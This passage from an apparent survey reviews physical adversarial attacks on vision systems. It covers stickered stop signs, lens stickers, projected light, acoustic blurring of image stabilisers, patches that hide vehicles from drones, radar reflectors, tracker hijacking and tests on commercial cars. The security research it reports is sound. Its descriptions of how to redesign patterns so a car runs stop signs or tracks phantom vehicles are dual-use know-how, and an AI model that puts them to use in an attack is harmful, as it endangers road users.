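Athalye and colleagues responded within months by 3D-printing a turtle with a computed pattern on its shell. They photographed it 100 times while walking around it. Inception v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

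The turtle is better evidence about angle than about distance. The program simulated every possible rotation, but its furthest camera position was only a fifth further away than its nearest. A car approaching a sign covers a far wider range of distances.

Eykholt and colleagues tested that wider range on a real stop sign. They designed black and white stickers by computer, using photographs of signs taken under varied conditions along with simulated changes in brightness and position. They first computed a pattern over the whole sign to find where changes had the most effect, then computed a second pattern confined to stickers in those places. The formula also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

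The stickers were meant to make a classifier read the sign as "Speed Limit 45". They succeeded in all 15 indoor photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 miles an hour, and sampled every tenth frame. The stickers worked in 84.8% of those frames, and a poster covering the whole sign worked in all of them. Stickers computed for a second classifier worked in 80% of the indoor photographs and 87.5% of the frames filmed from the car.

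However, the researchers had trained both classifiers themselves and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped the pictures at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the first classifier gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and the intended wrong label in 70%.

A real car has to find a sign before it can read it. In October 2017, the group behind the earlier objection replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, which reports that these signs did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A detector draws its own box around each object, and the box shifts slightly from frame to frame. The group expected this shifting to disrupt most patterns, and found "no evidence" that a pattern could survive all the changes in scale, angle, light and box position.

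By December 2017, three members of the group had fooled both detectors and made physical objects that worked, though only with large perturbations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Chen and colleagues objected that one of these signs blended into its background so well that people would also have trouble seeing it.

Chen and colleagues then used expectation over transformation to attack the object detector Faster R-CNN. The detector proposes many regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one, so the attack averaged the loss over all the proposed regions. It changed only the red part of the stop sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

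A pattern meant to look like a person succeeded in 87% of indoor photographs, and in 93% the detector at least failed to report a stop sign. For a drive-by test in a car park, Chen and colleagues put each printed sign next to a real one and approached from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 miles an hour. The detector recognised the real sign in every frame. It did much worse on the altered ones:

| Pattern | Frames | Reported as a stop sign | Reported as something else | Not detected |
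|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any wrong answer | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector missed the altered signs in 1,216 of 1,217 frames, so a majority vote over frames would not have helped. This largely settles the original question in the attackers' favour, at least for those who have the detector's parameters. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) also extended the sticker method to detectors and added stickers that make a detector report a stop sign where there is none.

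The test also shows how much a physical attack can depend on those parameters. When Chen and colleagues gave their 15 indoor photographs of the "person" sign to seven other detectors, they found a stop sign in 1 to 15 of the photographs, depending on the detector. With the pattern meant to cause any wrong answer, the other detectors each found the stop sign in at least 12. The attack also tended to fail at an angle of 60°, which Chen and colleagues had not simulated. Fainter patterns did far worse, and the faint version of the "person" sign succeeded in only 13% of indoor photographs.

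None of this answers the objection by Gilmer and colleagues that an attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another one. They also point out that the stickers are conspicuous. Chen and colleagues accept that a person would probably notice their patterns but not be fooled by them. The attacker's advantage over using a bag or a false sign is that human drivers would still stop, so the altered sign might stay up longer before anyone reported it.

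### Lenses, projectors and loudspeakers

A sticker on a camera lens affects every picture that camera takes, whereas a sticker on a sign affects only that sign, but for every camera that passes. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the attacker puts a mostly transparent sticker with small coloured dots on the lens. The sticker is too close to the lens to be in focus, so each dot appears in the picture as a faint, blurred spot. The attacker can choose the position, colour and size of the spots but can't draw fine detail. The sticker is in effect a universal perturbation, and nobody looking at the scene would see anything wrong with it.

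Zolfi and colleagues used a similar idea against object detectors in *The Translucent Patch* (2021). Their patch had to hide stop signs without hiding everything else, because a car's owner would soon notice if the camera detected nothing. It stopped the detector from finding about 42% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of other objects. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that Zolfi and colleagues also tried the patch on a Tesla.

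A lens sticker avoids most problems with distance and angle because it stays in the same place relative to the sensor. But someone has to touch the camera to attach it, and a driver who cleans the lens may remove it. The objection about access therefore still partly applies, although attaching a sticker to the outside of a camera is much easier than wiring a device into its cable.

The survey describes an attack called SLAP (short-lived adversarial perturbations), which projects a pattern of light onto an object such as a road sign, so the attacker doesn't need to touch it. The attacker can switch the projector on when the target car approaches and off afterwards, leaving no trace. The attack works poorly in bright sunlight because the projected pattern is harder to see.

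In the GhostImage attack, which Man, Li and Gerdes described in 2020, the attacker points the projector at the camera instead. Strong light reflects between the glass elements inside a lens and produces a "ghost", the pale shape that often appears in photographs taken towards the sun. The attacker can shape the projected light so that the ghost resembles an object or changes how an existing one looks. The ghost appears away from the light source in the picture, so the projector doesn't have to stand next to the object. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of attempts, depending on the distance between projector and camera. Aiming at a camera on a moving car is much harder than aiming at a fixed security camera.

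Sound can disturb a camera through its image stabiliser. Many cameras measure their own shaking with a small motion sensor and shift the lens or the picture to compensate. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji and colleagues played sound at a frequency that made the motion sensor register movement when there was none. The stabiliser compensated for this false movement and blurred the picture. An attacker can't add an arbitrary pattern to the picture this way, but can optimise the direction and strength of the blur against an object detector. Blur is much better at hiding objects than at creating particular false ones. The loudspeaker has to be close or powerful, and cameras without this kind of stabilisation aren't affected.

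Like a printed sticker, and unlike electronic interference with the cable, all these attacks get past authentication on the camera's link.

### A Jeep filmed from a drone

The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues provides the critics' best field evidence. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, thick vegetation and open desert, while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone flying at up to 400 feet. The Jeep carried one or more printed patches in some runs, and in others the patches lay on the ground along its route.

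Zhang and colleagues used three versions of Faster R-CNN to detect the Jeep. One was trained on satellite images of many kinds of object, another on overhead images of cars in towns, and the third on drone footage of a military Humvee in the desert. They computed the patches with full knowledge of each detector, kept the colours within a printable range, and made one patch robust to changes in scale. Adding the patches digitally to the detectors' training images reduced detection rates to nearly zero.

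Outdoors, the patches did cause detection errors at low altitude. At 100 feet, for instance, two of the detectors drew separate boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one box around all of it. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared.

The study gives no success rates for the printed patches, so it's unclear how often they worked below 100 feet or how sharply their effect declined. The detectors also had trouble without any patches. None had learned "Jeep" as a category, and the one trained on satellite pictures often labeled the Jeep a building. Zhang and colleagues counted the Jeep as found if the detector drew a box in the right place, whatever the label.

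They extrapolate from this to military aircraft, which might fly at 25,000 feet and watch from 250 kilometres away. They estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field, which would rule out hiding anything that moves. But a camera that can recognise a vehicle from that distance needs a very powerful lens, which would also enlarge a pattern on the vehicle's roof. The number of pixels that the pattern covers matters more than the altitude, so the limit of 100 feet applies only to this camera and these patches.

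They also calculate that even a patch with a 99% success rate would let the system identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second, a 1% failure rate gives 0.3 correct detections a second, but the calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, and a patch looks nearly the same from one frame to the next. Lu and colleagues noticed in 2017 that ordinary detector errors were quite random, whereas adversarial effects were consistent. A patch might therefore hide a vehicle for a long stretch and then fail for another, so hiding the vehicle for a whole journey would still be hard.

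Zhang and colleagues' stronger point is that the observer in their scenario, not the attacker, decides how high to fly and from which side to look. They advise the US military to enlarge or shrink pictures before analysing them, and to maintain separate detectors for objects of different apparent sizes, because a patch is unlikely to fool all the detectors.

### Reflectors against radar

The same study covered synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through vegetation. Paint and printed patterns don't work against it, because the attacker has to change the echo. A corner reflector, three metal plates joined at right angles, is a cheap way to do this. One a foot wide can return as much energy as a target of 500 square metres.

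Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors on radar images of military vehicles and measured a detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that rises as the detector finds more of the objects and names them correctly.

| Condition | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflector in the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
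| Reflector in the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining the detector on pictures that contained reflectors eliminated almost all of the effect. Zhang and colleagues add that reflectors make a place more conspicuous, since a bright spot on radar usually means something man-made and might prompt an analyst to look more closely.

This is a good argument against this particular trick, but a weaker one against adversarial attacks in general. The reflectors at the centres of the vehicles were a fixed obstruction, not one computed to fool the detector. Retraining also requires the military to know about the trick and to expect the same kind of reflectors in the same place. The researchers did not test larger reflectors, which they thought could hide a scene completely. They did look for the best positions for three reflectors on a few pictures by checking every possible location,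 and found that grouping them around a single vehicle worked best.

### Patches that worked from higher up

An Australian experiment found an effect from well above 100 feet. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roofs of three cars. They filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres (131 feet) up, and from a drone at 60 metres (197 feet). They also laid long printed strips on the ground around a car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the car.

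The measure was the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains any object, averaged over the video:

| Place and height | Position of the patch | Score as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | On the roof | 20–34% |
| Side street, 40 m | On the ground around the car | 43% and 75% |
| Car park, 60 m | On the roof | 21%, 51% and 75% |

The side-street results with roof patches include both moving and parked cars, in sun and shade. The strips on the ground worked better than the roof patches in digital tests but worse outdoors.

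The attack was easier for Du and colleagues because they knew the detector's parameters and computed each patch from hundreds of pictures of the same street or car park where they later tested it. A lower score also doesn't always hide a car. If a car normally scores 0.9, reducing the score to 75% of that leaves about 0.67, still above the usual threshold of 0.5.

They also printed only computed patterns, so the outdoor tests had no random pattern for comparison. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 29% in the side street and by 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the best computed patterns. Some of the outdoor effect may therefore come from covering the roof with any pattern. The weakest outdoor result in the car park, a 25% reduction, is smaller than the reduction from a random pattern in the digital test. The best outdoor results, reductions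 of around 80%, are harder to explain this way.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) presents new digital tests on the same kind of detector, but its outdoor results are the ones that Du and colleagues published in 2021. In the digital tests, even a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and a computed one cut it to 6%. Simulating rain, snow and fog while computing the patches did not make them better at reducing the objectness score and usually made them worse.

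Woo and Lee suggest that patches on the roof did better outdoors because they move with the car, while a strip on the ground loses its effect if it is slightly out of place. They cite work from 2024 which found that differences in how cameras process images can strongly affect how well a patch works. An attacker who tests a pattern with one camera therefore can't be sure it will work with another.

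### Attackers who can choose the distance

The drone results don't apply well to attackers who can get close. Someone trying to fool a door camera can walk up to the distance at which the pattern works, face the lens and hold still. The pattern then has to work over only a narrow range of views, so a smaller perturbation may be enough. The light near a door may also vary less than outdoor light does over a whole day.

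A road sign lies in between. The attacker can't choose how a car approaches, but knows that it will come along the road and get close. The pattern has to work early because the car must start braking while the sign is still small in the picture. Braking gently from 30 miles an hour, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 30 metres, or 98 feet. The indoor tests by Eykholt's and Chen's groups stopped at 40 feet, so only their drive-by recordings cover that distance. Chen's drive-by test is more convincing because the detector had to find the sign by itself and recognised the real one beside it from the start.

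The RAND advice to use several detectors would probably also help against these attackers. Chen's patterns worked at a wide range of distances but often failed on detectors other than the one they were made for. An attacker using a printed sign can't adjust it between frames, so the same sign would have to fool several unfamiliar models.

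## Whether one attack can meet all three conditions and harm a whole system

Researchers have answered each practical objection separately, but critics can still doubt that any single attack answers all three. An attacker can meet the real-time deadline by preparing a universal perturbation in advance, which usually requires the model's parameters. Without the parameters, an attacker can query the target, but queries take time, and some systems don't reveal their outputs. An attacker who can't alter the data can print a pattern, but most of the printed patterns that worked outdoors were made by people who had the detector's parameters.

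Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, spent 8 hours computing a universal perturbation that makes an object detector miss objects. Adding it to a picture then took 1.36 ms, fast enough for real-time use, compared with 370 ms for computing a perturbation for that one picture. The detector's mean average precision fell from 73% to 20%. Chow and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker can apply the finished pattern to any picture straight away. But they computed a separate pattern for each detector, using that detector's own gradients, and added it directly to the pixel values, so the attack is white-box in the usual sense and assumes free access to the input.

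Most of the attacks in earlier sections have similar gaps. In this table, "met" means the experiment satisfied the condition, and "assumed" means the experimenters gave the attacker what the condition requires.

| Attack | Deadline | Model's parameters | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal patterns in Pong (Tekgul and Marchal) | Met | Assumed | Assumed |
| ROOM (Guesmi and colleagues) | Met at 16 images a second, but not at 30 | Assumed | Assumed |
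| Noise bursts on spoken commands (Gong and colleagues) | Met | Not needed, but unlimited queries assumed | Assumed |
| Device on a USB camera's cable (Wu and colleagues) | Met with a fixed pattern | Assumed | Device demonstrated, without a success rate |
| Printed patches on a Jeep (Zhang and colleagues) | Met | Assumed | Met below about 100 feet |
| Dots on a lens (*Adversarial camera stickers*) | Met | Assumed | Met, if the attacker can touch the lens |

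None of these experiments met all three conditions, and some recent work has the same limitation. *AD$^2$* (2026) attacks complete driving systems without using their parameters, but it blurs the camera's pictures in software to imitate Poltergeist, an attack that uses sound to disturb image stabilisers. These results don't prove that the conditions are incompatible, since researchers often study one difficulty at a time, and measuring an attack's speed, for example, doesn't require printing it.

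The Carlini–Wagner audio attack, which Zhang and colleagues tested for RAND, may be the critics' best example. It made a speech recogniser transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", without a change that a listener would notice. But it required the recogniser's parameters and about a minute of computing for each second of audio, 60 times too slow for live speech. It also stopped working when they played the altered clips into a microphone and sent them by radio. An attacker could avoid the computing delay by recording the message in advance. The radio test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the recogniser couldn't properly transcribe the unaltered clips over the radio either.

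### Why the odds don't multiply

A critic might put numbers on the combined argument. If one attack in three meets the deadline, one in three works without the parameters and one in three can reach the model, then only one in 27 does all three. That calculation is correct only if the conditions are independent. In general,

P(T and M and D) = P(T) · P(M | T) · P(D | T and M)

where T means that the perturbation is ready in time, M that the attacker can make it without the target's parameters, and D that it reaches the model. The second and third factors can be much higher than one in three for a well-chosen attack.

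An attacker could compute a universal pattern on a surrogate model, print it and stick it on a road sign days before the car arrives. The attacker doesn't need to know the car's parameters or query its model, and the camera records the pattern along with the rest of the scene. The attack therefore meets all three conditions, but it may not fool the car's model.

An attack that meets all three conditions succeeds less often, because its pattern has to work on a different model and across changes in distance, angle and light. For example, the stop signs printed by Chen's group often failed to fool detectors they weren't made for.

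### Printed signs and commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this combination on four commercial cars from popular brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the detector version of the sticker method by Eykholt's group, and two later attacks called SIB and FTE. None of the original authors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. They used two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to compute the patterns, which they printed as stickers for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

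They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. An attack counted as a success if the car should have shown the driver the sign but didn't. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairs of car and sign made 30 combinations, and they tested each one three times.

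| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers by Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Overall, 6.67% of the attempts succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE worked on none of these four cars, although it had worked on a commercial car in its inventors' test.

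Two of the six stop sign patterns hid the sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. So one attack can reliably meet all three conditions against a commercial product. But an attacker who printed one of these patterns and waited for a random car would usually fail. An attacker targeting a particular model would have better odds, because they could rent one and try several patterns first.

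With only three runs, a pattern that works half the time would fail every time in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that occasionally work. The low speed also made hiding a sign harder, because it gave the camera more chances to see the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but under 4 seconds at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four.

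The test measured only what the car displayed. A driver looking at the road would still have seen a stop sign with stickers on it.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think memory may partly explain why so many attacks failed. They placed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing that spot.

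For a car with such a memory, an attacker hiding a sign must succeed all the way along the approach, while an attacker creating a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds on stretch i with probability fᵢ. Then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

creating succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

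If an attacker has a 50% chance of success on each of five stretches, they hide a sign 3% of the time but create one 97% of the time. Averaging over all frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues recalculated results for the published attacks in this way, using printed signs outdoors and attackers who knew the detector's parameters. The success rate for hiding a stop sign fell from 57% to 7% for the stickers, from 87% to 45% for SIB, and from 48% to 5% for FTE. Against six detectors whose parameters the attacker didn't use, SIB hid a sign 12% of the time but created a false one 64% of the time. Memory therefore makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to create a false one.

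The formulas assume that success on one stretch is independent of success on the next. But a printed pattern looks similar from neighbouring stretches, so if it works on one, it may well work on the next. In the extreme case, where it works on all five stretches or none, the chance of hiding the sign stays at 50%.

Memory also can't fully explain the road results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed twice had it. The commercial systems may differ too much from the public detectors used as surrogates for the attacks to transfer.

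### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

Errors may also cluster when an attack hides a moving vehicle. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch that works on 99% of frames allows one correct detection every 3.3 seconds. This is an average, so it holds whether or not the errors cluster, but clustering can greatly change the timing of the detections.

A 100-second video has 3,000 frames, and the detector finds the vehicle in about 30 of them. If the errors are independent, the detections are scattered through the video, and only about 5% of the gaps between them last longer than ten seconds. If the errors cluster, all 30 detections might come in the one second when the vehicle turns and the patch faces away from the camera, leaving the vehicle undetected for the other 99 seconds.

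Whether scattered detections are better for the observer depends on the tracker, the software that links detections in successive frames into the path of one object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes settings that earlier work recommended for video at 30 frames a second. Under these settings, the tracker starts following an object after detecting it in 6 frames in a row, and drops it after 60 frames without a match.

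For this tracker, clustered errors are worse for the attacker than independent ones. With independent errors, the chance of six correct detections in a row is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, so the tracker would practically never start to follow the vehicle. If the tracker was already following the vehicle, it would lose the vehicle after an average of 83 frames, or 2.8 seconds. With clustered errors, the tracker would start to follow the vehicle a fifth of a second into the good second and continue for up to two seconds after the detections stopped.

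Zhang and colleagues had in mind a smarter tracker that could build an accurate track from a single detection every 3.3 seconds. That seems plausible for one vehicle on an empty desert road. But a vehicle travelling at 30 mph moves about 45 metres between detections, so in traffic the software might be unable to match a detection to the right vehicle. A surveillance system could also skip tracking and send every detection to an analyst. But if the detector made a false detection in one frame out of a thousand, the analyst would get 108 false alarms an hour from each camera.

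### From missed signs to traffic violations

A car with a tracker doesn't need to recognise a stop sign in every frame. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group as the commercial tests, measured how much difference this makes. The researchers printed stop signs with published attack patterns, placed them beside a road and filmed them along the direction of travel, from 45 metres away down to 4. For each range of distances, they recorded how often each detector missed the sign. They then simulated a car with a full driving system, including a tracker, a route planner and brakes. As the car approached a sign, the program randomly deleted detections at the rate measured for that distance.

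None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the strongest had an average success rate of 71.2% per frame. The sign patterns worked much better from far away than close up. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one detector still found the sign altered to fool it. If misses are independent, the chance of it missing the sign in six frames in a row is less than one in a million.

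The 71.2% figure is also misleading because it includes five distance ranges, all beyond 20 metres, where the same detector never found even an unaltered sign. Across the four ranges within 20 metres, the detector missed the altered sign in an average of about 35% of frames and the unaltered sign in about 24%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's behaviour. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for signs of every size equally. But a sign of width L, at distance D from a camera with focal length f, has an apparent size s = Lf/D. For a car at constant speed v and a camera taking η frames a second, the number of frames the camera records per unit of apparent size is

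ηLf / (vs²)

The camera therefore records four times as many frames with the sign about 30 pixels wide as with it about 60 pixels wide. The redesigned attack used these proportions and focused on distances at which the detector could normally see the sign and the car could still stop, since a missed detection doesn't matter once it is too late to brake.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Signs run with the original pattern | Signs run with the redesigned pattern |
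|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Each rate comes from only ten runs, and the 10% result needed an extra adjustment to the pattern. In most rows, the differences are still too large to be due to chance. The original attacks failed partly because their designers hadn't considered the rest of the car, which is much easier to fix than a fundamental limit would be.

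The zeros also depend on the settings. With a different tracker and gentler braking, the original FTE pattern made the car run as many as half of the signs at 35 mph. In the pedestrian simulations, the car hit the person in about 47% of runs with an existing printed T-shirt pattern and about 82% with the redesigned one. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the car hit someone in an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions may have happened without the pattern.

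These attackers knew the detector's parameters, so the redesign doesn't answer the combined argument. Deleting detections at random may also have understated the danger, since a tracker is more likely to lose a sign when the detector misses it in several consecutive frames. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between missed detections and actual driving errors as a reason to test attacks on real hardware, where the car's response changes what its camera records next.

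### Attacking the tracker

With the recommended settings, an attacker who only hides an object has to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. Jia, Lu and colleagues calculated that this requires a success rate above 98%, which no attack on detectors had reached by 2019. Their alternative, tracker hijacking, exploits the tracker's predictions.

Suppose a car is following another car. The perturbation erases the detector's box around the car in front and creates a similar box slightly to one side. Because the false box overlaps the predicted position, the tracker matches it to the same car and calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the perturbation stops, the tracker predicts a position too far to the side to match the real car. It then tracks a car that isn't there for up to 60 frames, and doesn't track the real one until it has appeared in six frames in a row.

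In 20 clips of recorded driving, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time.

The attack is more dangerous when it creates a phantom car than when it hides a real one. Moving a parked car's track into the road creates a phantom that lasts two seconds, long enough to trigger emergency braking. The attack can hide the car in front for only 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels less than three metres.

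The objection that one attack must meet all three conditions also applies to the work of Jia and colleagues, who used the detector's gradients and computed a new patch for each frame of a stored video. A printed patch can't change from one frame to the next, although a screen on the back of a vehicle might be able to. Their result still shows that a tracker isn't a reliable defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

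### Several kinds of sensor

A printed patch doesn't affect radar, so combining data from several sensors, known as fusion, seems a natural defence. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that attacks were limited to one kind of sensor and that a system with several kinds would probably defeat them. They didn't test this with an attack, and their evidence on fusion is a case study of an accident.

In March 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions, and US accident investigators reported that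 the change would have prevented the collision.

Nobody attacked that car, but the accident shows that adding sensors isn't enough. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. They recommend software that keeps a record of every object around the vehicle and matches new detections to it, whatever their labels. An attacker might have been able to defeat the original Uber software by making a pedestrian's label keep changing, without hiding the pedestrian.

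Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, had already designed an object whose shape fools a camera and lidar together, so the claim that attacks affect only one kind of sensor was out of date. They 3D-printed the object, recorded it with real sensors, and found that the attack transferred between fusion algorithms. The object needs no computation as the car approaches and no access to the car's data. However, it is bulkier than a sticker, and a driver might avoid it simply because it is an obstacle.

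How many sensors an attacker must fool also depends on the rule for combining them, and no simple rule protects equally well against hidden objects and phantom ones. If the car reacts only when camera and lidar agree, an attacker can hide an object by fooling either one. If it reacts when either detects something, the attacker has to fool both to hide an object but only one to create a phantom.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles and found that only a few targeted sensor fusion and that there was little testing in real conditions. Their own attack combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create phantom objects, but they tested it only in simulation. This work shows that sensor fusion can fail under attack, but not how often an attacker could make it fail on the road.

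Some cars don't combine sensors in this way. Wang and colleagues checked the manuals and websites of the brands they tested and found no evidence that sign recognition used anything but a camera. Advanced systems can look up permanent stop signs on a detailed map, but a map can't show where other vehicles are. In *Demo* (2021), DiPalma, Wang and colleagues put a patch on the back of a simulated truck, and a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software with camera-based perception failed to detect the truck and crashed into it. The researchers had full knowledge of the detector and showed the attack on video, but didn't give a success rate.

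### Emergency brakes, drivers and analysts

Even a car that misjudges the road may not crash. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated what happens after an attack succeeds on OpenPilot, a driver assistance system that supports more than 300 models of car. They falsified the outputs of OpenPilot's machine learning model by amounts reported in earlier attacks, rather than showing it real patches. One attack made the car in front seem 10 to 38 metres further away, and another altered the curve of the car's planned path.

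Without any protection, every run ended in an accident. Different protections prevented these shares of them:

| Protection | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking based on the falsified data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

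Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented all accidents caused by the false distance. This supports RAND's advice to use several sensors, but only if the attack leaves one of them unaffected. Braking did much less to stop a car from leaving its lane. When both attacks happened together, a driver with automatic braking did worse than a driver alone, because the brakes took priority over the driver's steering.

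Drivers who reacted within one second prevented 78% of the accidents from false steering, while those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. Real drivers may be even slower if they have stopped paying attention because the system usually works. But OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, mostly when the car in front braked suddenly, so a safer system might give drivers more time.

In a work-in-progress paper, Li, Dai and Xiong tested three object-hiding attacks against two detectors in a driving simulator. None had a high success rate once the car was moving and the tests took the rest of the system into account. But the detectors still failed at distances where human drivers would expect to start braking. Li, Dai and Xiong suggest including drivers in future tests, since a driver who expects the car to brake may wait too long before intervening.

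Human review is weaker in the military scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, because the model doesn't flag images of hidden vehicles for analysts. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack would work only once if the military noticed it, since engineers could retrain the model on examples. They estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks and sending out a software update would take hours. Noticing the attack is harder, and may depend on how often someone checks unflagged images. If one unflagged image in 10,000 contained a hidden vehicle, an analyst who checked 1,000 at random each day would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a hidden vehicle on a given day.
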